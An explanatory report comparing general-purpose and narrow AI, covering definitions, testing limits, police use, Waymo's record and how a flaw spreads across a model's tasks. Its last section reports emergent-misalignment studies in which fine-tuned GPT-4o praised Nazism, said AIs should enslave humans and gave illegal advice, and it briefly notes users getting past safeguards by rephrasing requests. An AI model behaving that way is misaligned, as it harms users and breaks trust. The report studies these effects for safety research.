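# Why general-purpose AI calls for more caution than narrow AI, and whether safety should come before capability

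## What "narrow" and "general-purpose" mean

Narrow AI is built and tested for one task or a small family of related tasks. Examples include programs that play chess, rank search results or sort photographs of animals by species. General-purpose AI can perform a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. The best-known examples are the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a tax form. The celebrated AI successes of the 2010s, such as beating the best human players at Go, came from narrow systems. General-purpose systems reached a mass public only when ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

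Since then, much of the worry about AI, and much new law, has focused on general-purpose systems. Whether their breadth calls for extra caution depends partly on what breadth means, and researchers and lawmakers do not all distinguish narrow from general-purpose systems in the same way.

### How developers train each kind

Almost all prominent AI systems today, both narrow and general-purpose, are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve a numerical score. Narrow and general-purpose systems differ mainly in what that score measures.

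For a narrow system, the score measures success at the task itself. In image recognition, for example, the developers collect photographs with correct labels. The network assigns a probability to every possible label for a photograph, and its score is better the more probability it gave to the right one. The training procedure then works out which small changes to the weights would have raised the score, makes them, and moves on to the next photograph. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method behind systems that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Developers define a task, collect past cases with known answers, and hope that a system that reproduces those answers will also be right about new cases. A game-playing program can be trained without labels, because winning supplies the score. In either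 case, the developers know from the start what the system is for, and a new task usually means building a new model from scratch.

Developers start building a general-purpose model with pre-training, in which they feed a neural network a huge amount of text, often with images and sound, and have it predict missing pieces, such as the next word of a sentence. Researchers call this self-supervision, because the text already contains the answers and nobody has to label it. Hardly anyone wants these predictions for their own sake. Some people have called language models narrow because pre-training is a single task with a single score. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training on this one task produces a broad system. To predict the next line of a computer program or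 the last step of a proof, a network has to learn some programming and some mathematics.

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a "base model", which developers then train further. They may fine-tune it, which means training it on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. They may also reward outputs that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a checker can confirm as correct. Wang and colleagues argue that these later steps customise a general-purpose model without changing its basic nature. The model still works from the internal representation it formed in pre-training, which serves many tasks.

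How a system was trained is a good but imperfect clue to whether it is narrow or general-purpose, because some developers use self-supervision to build models for one specific job.

### A scientific definition and a legal one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines narrow AI as a model or system designed for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks and does not specialise in a single function or domain. The European Union's 2024 AI Act does not define narrow AI, but its Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

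Neither text specifies how many tasks a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that companies can use to check whether the law covers their models. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computing. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission found no other kind of output that gives models so wide a range of abilities.

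The Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" and uses the threshold only as a starting presumption. The final classification is a judgement about the range of tasks a model can do well. A model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, is not general-purpose if all it can do well is transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

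Both texts also separate a model from a system. The model is the trained network. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, it becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-5 was a model, and ChatGPT was a system that combined several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. However, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents without finding clear, consistent definitions of the two terms. It proposes that the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, and that the system is the model plus everything around it, including the interface.

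This matters for caution because a restriction on a system can leave the model inside it unchanged. Sun and colleagues give the example of Italy, whose data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI, its developer, added disclosures for users, but the model probably still retained what it had learned from the data.

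General-purpose AI is also different from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. General-purpose AI is already in everyday use. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, so the term requires a level of performance as well as breadth, and people define that level very differently. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that autonomously does essentially all human intellectual work at or above top expert level. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Aguirre also mentions leaked documents in which a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by how much money it would make for OpenAI. Because these definitions differ so much, some writers say AGI has already arrived and others say it has not, even though they may be looking at the same systems. The case for treating general-purpose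 AI with special care does not depend on settling that dispute.

### Scope, behaviour and results

Aguirre also distinguishes narrow from general-purpose systems by what people can predict about them: their scope (the domains in which they operate), their behaviour (the sorts of things they do there) and their results (the actual outputs). A narrow system has predictable scope and behaviour but can give unpredictable results. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, since anyone who could foresee them could play as well as the program, but it generally does nothing except play chess. Aguirre compares this to conventional software, which may compute an answer that surprises its programmers but rarely does a kind of thing they did not program it to do.

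With a general-purpose system, all three can be unpredictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4, an earlier language model, to generate text accurately, and it developed many capabilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre's explanation is that the training text records people carrying out many different tasks, and a network that has to predict the text must in effect learn to carry them out too. Nobody listed those tasks beforehand, so the system's design doesn't show its scope.

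The test has an advantage over counting tasks because it shows what a safety engineer would most like to know, which is whether the makers can say in advance what to check. But predictability depends on the observer as well as the system. Researchers who studied a language model for ten years would presumably get better at predicting what it does, without the model becoming any narrower. Unpredictable scope is therefore better treated as a usual sign of generality than as its definition.

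### Some hard cases

A chess program is narrow under every definition, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, according to the Commission. The classification is less clear for a program that also plays other games. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games, as general-purpose, presumably because the same method adapted to all of them. But the Commission's example of a model that is not general-purpose covers playing "chess or video games".

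**AlphaFold**, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and experts disagree about whether it is narrow. Aguirre lists it as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report* classes its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because models of this type adapt to a variety of tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind to them and designing certain peptides. Part of the disagreement comes from the versions, since AlphaFold 3 handles more classes of molecule than the original. Most of it comes from deciding what counts as one task, because a biochemist sees several different jobs in that list where almost anyone else sees one family of jobs about molecules. By Aguirre's test, the second view is better, since AlphaFold 3 may return a surprising structure but its users know that they will get something about molecules. It fits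 best with narrow AI, though its range is unusually wide for a narrow system.

A **driverless car** is narrow too, even though driving is hard. Roads are what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an open-ended domain, one with so many possible situations that developers cannot anticipate and test them all. Nobody may be able to predict exactly what will result at a flooded junction with a broken traffic light, but everyone knows that the car will steer, brake and accelerate. However, the same report counts robotics models such as Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA as general-purpose, so a manufacturer that built its driving software on a model of that kind would be selling a narrow product with a general-purpose model inside.

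A **chatbot sold for one job**, such as an airline's refund assistant, is usually made by adding instructions and filters to someone else's general-purpose model. The model remains general-purpose. The EU AI Act also calls the whole system general-purpose if it is based on such a model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes", regardless of how the airline advertises it. If a passenger can get the assistant to write software, it is still a general-purpose system. If the instructions and filters confine it to refunds, it is a narrow system built around a general-purpose model. They may not fully confine it, because users of current systems can sometimes get past a safeguard by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

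The last case is a **language model fine-tuned on one task**, such as a bank's model for predicting which loans will fail. Wang and colleagues hold that it is still a general-purpose model, because fine-tuning modifies a working model rather than creating a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes a similar approach to legal responsibility. It treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation, which few companies do. Two models might therefore predict bad loans equally well but belong to different categories, because one began as a language model and may retain abilities the bank didn't ask for. The two approaches could give different answers in the extreme case where fine-tuning wiped out the model's other abilities. The Commission's guidelines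 consider what a model can competently do, so they would suggest that it is narrow, while its origins would still suggest that it is general-purpose.

### Breadth, skill, autonomy and alignment

These cases are hard because generality comes in degrees. In an influential 2023 scheme for classifying AI, Morris and colleagues rated breadth as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this binary and proposed five levels based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. A system at the fifth level can do all human cognitive tasks in every domain. Aguirre likewise describes narrow and general-purpose AI as points on a continuous spectrum. A chess program and a large language model are far apart on it, with MuZero and AlphaFold 3 somewhere between them.

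Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can perform or quickly learn, which is separate from how well it performs them. A chess program can beat every human and be useless for anything else. Language models have been broad but uneven. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described their abilities as "jagged", because the models gave expert-level answers to graduate science questions but failed at some basic tasks.

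Autonomy, which is distinct from generality, is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval. Aguirre places systems on a spectrum from passive tools, which supply information for a person to act on, to agents that take actions themselves. A driverless car has a great deal of autonomy but very little generality, while a chatbot that only answers questions can be very general but has little autonomy. Developers can raise a model's autonomy without retraining it by adding software, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, keep a memory, browse the web and operate a computer. The result is an AI agent, which the European Commission notes will typically contain a general-purpose model. Because products now often combine generality and autonomy, it is easy to blame one for the effects of the other. Aguirre's alarm is about systems that combine high autonomy, generality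 and intelligence.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers, users and society may each want different things, so Aguirre distinguishes an AI that obeys its user from one that acts on its own judgement for the common good, with a range of compromises in between. Alignment is also separate from breadth, so a narrow system can be misaligned. For example, a program that recommends articles and is scored only on clicks can be very effective at getting clicks when its makers wanted satisfied readers.

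### Whether generality is an illusion

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that the notion of general intelligence is a mistake. People define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it, which is circular. Evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world. Walking feels easy to us and is hard for machines, while chess is the reverse. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, plays far worse than an ordinary computer program, so when we call him good at chess, we mean good for a human. On this view, we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

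They add that the "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem, and that a system that spread finite resources over unlimited tasks would have almost nothing for each. They propose dropping AGI as the field's goal and instead measuring how fast a system acquires useful new skills.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say human brains could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem to be right on that specific point.

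This argument does little to weaken the distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI, though. A language model does more kinds of work than a chess program, whether or not a universal intelligence is possible. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that humans can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of things, which is most of what "general-purpose" means. The No Free Lunch theorem concerns all possible problems, whereas the tasks people care about have a lot in common, and they concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Aguirre's test does not mention human abilities. Even adaptability, the proposed replacement, raises the original concern, because the makers of a system that can quickly learn many new tasks will struggle to predict what it will end up doing.

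The objection is a bigger problem for the concept of AGI, since most definitions of AGI compare it with humans. It is also a reason to doubt that generality can be measured exactly. There is no natural unit of "one task", as the dispute over AlphaFold shows, so comparisons of breadth are rough rankings that are reliable at the extremes but not in the middle. A rough ranking is enough to state the two claims based on it.

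This report examines two claims. The first is that an AI system's generality is in itself a reason to develop it more cautiously than a narrow system. The second is that safety practice, meaning the methods, evidence, staff and rules that people use to find and control AI's hazards, should mature before capabilities advance.

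## Why a general-purpose system is harder to test

Generality may itself call for caution, partly because it makes ordinary safety testing less effective. Engineers testing a narrow system know what it is for, so they know which cases to try and what counts as a failure, but those testing a general-purpose system often know neither.

### How developers test a narrow system

Assurance is evidence that justifies confidence in a system's safety for a stated use. IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes, is an example of how developers and regulators gather this evidence for a narrow system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018.

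Regulators begin by fixing the task a medical device is meant to do, which they call its "intended use". IDx-DR is meant to examine photographs of a patient's retinas and detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. If it does, the doctor refers the patient to an eye specialist. The manufacturer has to show that IDx-DR works for that purpose, and nobody expects it to find glaucoma or cancer.

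They also fix the operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. For IDx-DR, the domain was adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one model of camera. A driverless car's domain covers things like cities, types of road and weather. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) how the standard scale of driving automation relies on this idea. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, while a Level 5 car, which nobody has built, would do so under all conditions.

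When the task and domain are fixed, developers can run the system on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the FDA reported, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had the disease and 89.5% of those who did not. It missed about one sick patient in eight. The FDA knew this miss rate, although whether it is acceptable depends on what happens to those patients and how many of them an ordinary clinic would have missed anyway.

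An average can hide bad results for some people. Suppose a program gives the right answer for 99% of patients in an ethnic group that makes up four-fifths of the population, but for only 79% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 95%. Developers therefore calculate error rates separately by ethnicity, sex, age and anything else that might matter. They also write down which uses they have validated and where the system is weak. The FDA, for example, advised against using IDx-DR on pregnant patients or on people who had had laser treatment or surgery on the eye.

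Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that developers do much of the work needed to test a narrow system while building it, because training requires a defined task and a set of cases with known answers. Evidence also accumulates, because a study of one facial recognition system is informative about the next. Narrow systems are also slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough of them for regulators and auditors to keep up.

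Narrow AI can also be unsafe, and Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, acknowledge its poor record in criminal justice. But outsiders can often prove that a narrow system is bad. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for classifying gender from faces misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. They could show this because everyone agreed on the correct answers.

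### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of real cases. It passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, the probability of 3,000 passes in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so someone who has seen 3,000 clean tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

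The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Evidence for a failure rate below one in a million therefore requires three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would weaken the conclusion to a failure rate below about 1 in 630.

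The rule holds only if the tests are independent, so 3,000 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 3,000 different questions. The system must also stay unchanged after testing, and the testers must recognise failures when they see them. Most importantly for general-purpose AI, the tests must be a random sample of real use. The developers of IDx-DR could meet that condition reasonably well by testing the system on patients in the kind of clinic where doctors would use it.

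A police force might test a general-purpose assistant on 3,000 emails and meeting notes and find no failures. Officers might then use it for those tasks 90% of the time, but the other 10% of the time they might ask it to rank reports of domestic abuse by urgency, which nobody tested. The tests support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on emails and notes, but they set no statistical limit on the failure rate for ranking. In the worst case, the assistant fails at ranking every time, and its overall failure rate is just over 10%.

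More tests of the same kind would hardly help. If a share *q* of real use falls outside what the testers sampled, the worst-case failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 3/*n*, which never falls below *q*. If *q* is 10%, the worst case is still about 10% after three million emails without a failure.

That worst case is too pessimistic as a prediction. A model that writes good emails probably has at least some ability to rank reports, and people who know similar models can make an educated guess about how well it would do. But they would be basing that guess on their experience of other models, whose abilities are uneven, rather than on the 3,000 tests.

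The force also can't find out *q* in advance, because its officers will keep thinking of new things to ask. Doctors can misuse a medical device too, but IDx-DR is useless for almost everything except its intended use, which discourages misuse. A general-purpose model, as Relins and Birks put it, will attempt any task that someone can describe in ordinary language. Some users may also be trying to make it misbehave. Because they choose their prompts deliberately, they may find and share one that only one person in a million would stumble on.

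### The curse of flexibility

Software engineers met a milder form of this problem long before language models. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies to AI what Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Leveson is a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that manages hazards across machines, people and procedures together. Bridge designers are limited by the strength of their materials. Programmers have no such limit and can always add another function, so the only limit is how much complexity people can understand. When something goes wrong, competition and tight budgets encourage programmers to patch the software instead of rethinking the design. In Leveson's view, the worst trouble comes when no one has a clear idea of what a program is meant to do or what it must never do.

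Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case, because even its developers understand little of how it works internally. The business model makes this worse, because many companies build products on a model that another company trained, which puts more distance between the programmers and the people who know what could go wrong in a hospital or a police station.

The curse of flexibility is a much better argument against software that is both flexible and opaque than against flexibility alone. Spreadsheets are flexible too. People plan weddings and run banks with them, and nobody expects the maker to have tested every use. But a spreadsheet formula follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input, so an auditor who doubts a result can trace it, while nobody can yet do that for a language model's answer.

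Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because safety is a property of a whole system in use, including its operators and the rules they follow. This is partly a point about wording, since by the same reasoning no kitchen knife or chess program is safe in isolation. More importantly, if safety depends on the setting, a developer's tests of a model cannot replace tests of each use people make of it, and a general-purpose model has a great many uses.

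### Police work as an example

Relins and Birks examine what this means for policing. British police forces are short of money and spend much of their time on paperwork, so a model that can draft reports, summarise intelligence and sort incoming calls is very attractive. Guidance for police AI usually asks that a system be accurate, unbiased, explainable and accountable. Relins and Birks argue that all four are harder to ensure in a general-purpose system.

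Accuracy is harder to measure because many outputs have no agreed right answer. Testers can check whether a risk score is well calibrated, but a summary of a witness statement can contain only true sentences and still mislead by omitting a crucial detail. Automatic checks may also miss a lot. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, which gave models programming tasks with automatic tests and found that code that passed was often still unfit for use. Results also transfer poorly between tasks, so a model's success at summarising burglary reports is only weak evidence of how well it would summarise child protection referrals.

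Bias in a narrow system appears as a difference in error rates between groups, but in a general-purpose model it can also appear in the wording. A model might describe people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another, behaving in the same way, as "distressed". Bai and colleagues found in 2025 that language models that passed standard bias tests still associated race with criminality and weapons, and that these associations affected the models' later decisions. Relins and Birks take this as a reason to distrust the standard tests, but it also shows that researchers can measure such bias indirectly. Police forces lack a routine, affordable way to do so on thousands of pages of text and after every update to the model.

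**Explainability** is a particular problem with general-purpose models because they readily produce explanations of their answers that may be wrong. With a narrow system, analysts can vary one input at a time and see how the score changes, or choose a model simple enough to read. A force that rents a language model over the internet cannot inspect its internal workings. It can prompt the model to explain an answer, but Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that such explanations often omit the factors that determined the answer, and Arcuschin and colleagues found the same fault in commercial models in 2025. An officer who reads a plausible explanation may therefore become more confident without learning anything about how the model reached its answer.

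Accountability depends on knowing where the machine's work ends and a person's judgement begins. That is easy enough when the machine produces a score, but much harder when it writes three pages of analysis that read like a colleague's. Relins and Birks add that fluent prose is hard to resist. They cite an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. That experiment was about political persuasion, so it does not show that the same happens in a typical police summary.

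The two usual remedies are to have experts evaluate the system before deployment and to have a person check its outputs afterwards. Relins and Birks think both are much less effective for general-purpose AI. Experts need criteria, methods and earlier findings, which do not yet exist for most of its uses in policing.

Human review is harder for a summary than for a risk score. A reviewer can add what a risk score left out, such as what the officer saw at the house, but can find the mistakes in a summary of 200 pages only by reading all 200 pages. On this view, a police force that checks its summaries properly loses the time they were supposed to save.

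This is too strong as a general rule, because checking work is often quicker than doing it. If the summary gives a page number for every claim, a reviewer can confirm each one in minutes. But page numbers don't help the reviewer find what the summary left out. The dilemma is therefore real for tasks where omission is the main danger, including many police tasks.

Many vendors sell a general-purpose model inside a product with a single purpose, such as a tool that only summarises witness statements. Relins and Birks would still classify such a product as general-purpose. They want the classification to follow "the model, not the wrapper", because the model's learned biases, open-ended language and unreliable explanations carry over into every product built on it. They would apply the same rule to a chain of programs, treating the whole chain as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs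 even one step.

They mainly recommend that police forces pause the operational use of general-purpose models. The pause would end for each task once researchers had methods to evaluate the models in that police setting and enough findings to describe how the models behave there. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient, and could suspend its approval if the model changed. They argue that the evidence has to come first because a force that has spent the money, retrained its staff and promised savings will find it very hard to stop. They also prefer narrow tools wherever these would do the job.

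The pause would apply only to what police forces deploy, not to what AI companies develop, and it has a stated condition for ending. Both features make it easier to defend than an open-ended ban. One drawback is that officers would have to wait for benefits that Relins and Birks accept are real. The pause could also delay the evidence needed to end it, if findings about real police work could come only from using the models in that work. Forces could avoid much of that problem by running a model on closed cases, or alongside officers who never see its output.

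### Waymo's record on city streets and freeways

Driverless cars show how much testing can establish about a narrow system and the limits of that testing. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. To make the comparison fair, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, matched the human figures to the vehicle types, road types and locations in Waymo's driving.

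The rule of three applies to miles as well as to separate tests. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars drove 67.1 million miles without a crash that seriously injured or killed anyone. That supports a rate under 3/67.1, or about 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars also had no such crashes, but they drove only 8.6 million miles. The limit there is about 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone does not yet show that the cars are safer than people. Deaths are rarer, and Waymo does not report them separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

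*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, reached a similar result. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars had 4% more crashes, though the sample was small. Counting failures took a lot of judgement, even for a task as well defined as driving. The researchers read each written crash account from several companies to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they warn that nobody can keep doing this as the fleets grow.

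The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two limitations of the study. The first is that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its cars' crashes also set off airbags 82% less often, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. The second limitation, which is harder to answer, is that the driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Waymo's own comparison also leaves freeways out, because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

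On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. The DMV called the driving into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, so Waymo had known about the problem for months without fixing it.

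Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in only five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept driving on ordinary streets.

The excellent crash figures are compatible with the ban because they describe ordinary streets, and a car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count. The episode also shows that a system with a fixed task can still be hard to test. Waymo's cars only drive, but road crews, police officers and the weather keep creating situations that nobody put in the test set. Smart Cities Dive mentions Waymo cars that drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Some of the difficulty that people attribute to generality comes from working in an open environment, which a narrow system may also have to do.

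The narrow task did give the DMV a good way to respond. It could describe the failure precisely and remove freeways from the cars' operating domain while leaving the rest alone. Regulators would struggle to do the same with a general-purpose model, because nobody has a full list of its uses from which to remove the dangerous ones. Developers can train a model to refuse certain topics, but that is much less reliable than keeping cars off freeways.

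### Whether limits and better tests can close the gap

However, a deployer can restrict a general-purpose model to a narrow task. A police force could use one only to sort online crime reports into twelve categories, with software that rejects any other output. It could then test the model on 3,000 past reports that experienced staff had categorised, count its mistakes and compare them across groups of victims. Almost every step used to assure a narrow system would be possible, as long as the force kept the same version of the model. Dobbe's account of system safety supports this approach. Pilots fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because the rest of the aviation system can cope with a bad forecast.

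In a case like this, the rule about the model and the wrapper seems too strict. Measuring accuracy depends mostly on whether the output has a right answer that someone can check, and a category has one, whatever kind of model produced it. A wrapper that confines the model to summaries helps much less, because the summaries are still free text. People also tend to stretch the limits on a system's use. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like a minor administrative convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern.

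Deployment limits work well for particular products, but only because they give up most of the system's generality. They do not help with a chatbot that a company sells to the public for any purpose.

A more optimistic reply is that evaluation methods are improving. Researchers once had only narrow measures for single tasks, but they now have tests of legal, medical and scientific reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. A company with millions of users can also draw test cases from their actual requests, which are much closer to a random sample of real use than anything it could invent beforehand.

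This helps a lot with common uses, but less with rare or new ones. Records of use exist only after release, and they cover only past requests. Someone also has to judge the answers. People do this slowly, and if another AI model does it, someone has to test that model too. Dobbe quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

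Relins and Birks are less pessimistic than some of their language suggests. They write that accuracy "cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs", yet they call the evaluation work that would end their pause feasible. Both can be true if researchers evaluate one police task at a time. That would be real progress, but it would provide assurance only for the tasks evaluated, and the model will always be able to attempt others.

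A third reply is that generality may make a system safer. Narrow systems tend to fail on odd cases, while a model with broad knowledge might recognise that a row of cones and a waving police officer mean the road is closed. Waymo already relies on human general intelligence for some of these cases. When a car meets an unusual situation, it can contact a person for help interpreting its surroundings.

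A broader driving model may plausibly handle odd cases better than a narrow one, but this would be hard to verify. Odd cases are rare and varied, so testers would need an enormous number of miles to show the improvement, and the broader model might also make new mistakes. For any driving model, crashes per mile would eventually reveal the net effect. There is no equivalent measure for a model that writes police intelligence summaries, so a force might not find out for years whether it handles odd cases better or worse than narrow tools.

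## How one flaw can spread across a general-purpose model's tasks

A general-purpose language model is a single network, and training it on one task can change its behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated. A developer who changes how the model writes code therefore also needs to recheck how it answers medical questions. Testing would be easier if each task had its own separate program.

### Why tasks share machinery

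A language model runs every request, whether about law, medicine or programming, through layers of the same network. Each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can link some patterns in these numbers, called features, to concepts or habits such as sarcasm. The same feature may be active in a film review and in advice about a car. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that they could change whether a model refused harmful requests by shifting its activations along a single direction.

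This sharing is a large part of why the models are general. A network that has learned to follow an argument can apply that skill to a contract or a proof, and to tasks nobody trained it for.

A toy example with made-up numbers shows how a flaw can spread in the same way. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is *s* + *c* on programming questions and *s* + *m* on medical ones. Here *s* is a general tendency to cause harm, while *c* and *m* are habits specific to programming and medicine. All three start at zero. A company then trains the model on bad code until *s* + *c* reaches 10. Standard training changes *s* and *c* equally, because each contributes equally to the score, so both end at 5. The tendency to give harmful medical answers, *s* + *m*, therefore rises to 5, although the training data contained nothing about medicine.

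### Training on insecure code

Researchers discovered the best-known real case by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. They first released the results in February 2025, and the later *Nature* version adds new experiments.

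As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80% of the time on new programming requests. But it also began giving malicious answers to harmless questions. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice.

To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

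They also trained three kinds of comparison model:

- Models trained on secure code, in otherwise very similar conditions.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly requesting it, for example for a lesson on security.
- "Jailbroken" models, trained to comply with harmful requests.

None of these became misaligned in a similar way. The models that wrote insecure code on request are the most informative, because their code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the training examples matters as well as their content. The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training.

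Betley and colleagues called the effect **emergent misalignment** and also produced it with training data that contained no code. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue thousands of number sequences, and trained another copy on the results, leaving out the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The second copy became misaligned too, especially when questions had the same format as the training data. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it does not depend on the extra training that companies use to make models helpful and safe.

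Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions to bring out misalignment, so the 20% figure doesn't estimate how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use. They acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm. The comparison with the model before fine-tuning is much stronger evidence, because that model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

### Villains in the training text

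Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* after training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer it generates instead of examples to copy. A score contains very little information about how to behave maliciously, which suggests that the model was drawing on something it had already learned.

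"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning that made it misaligned, and found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, named the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them.

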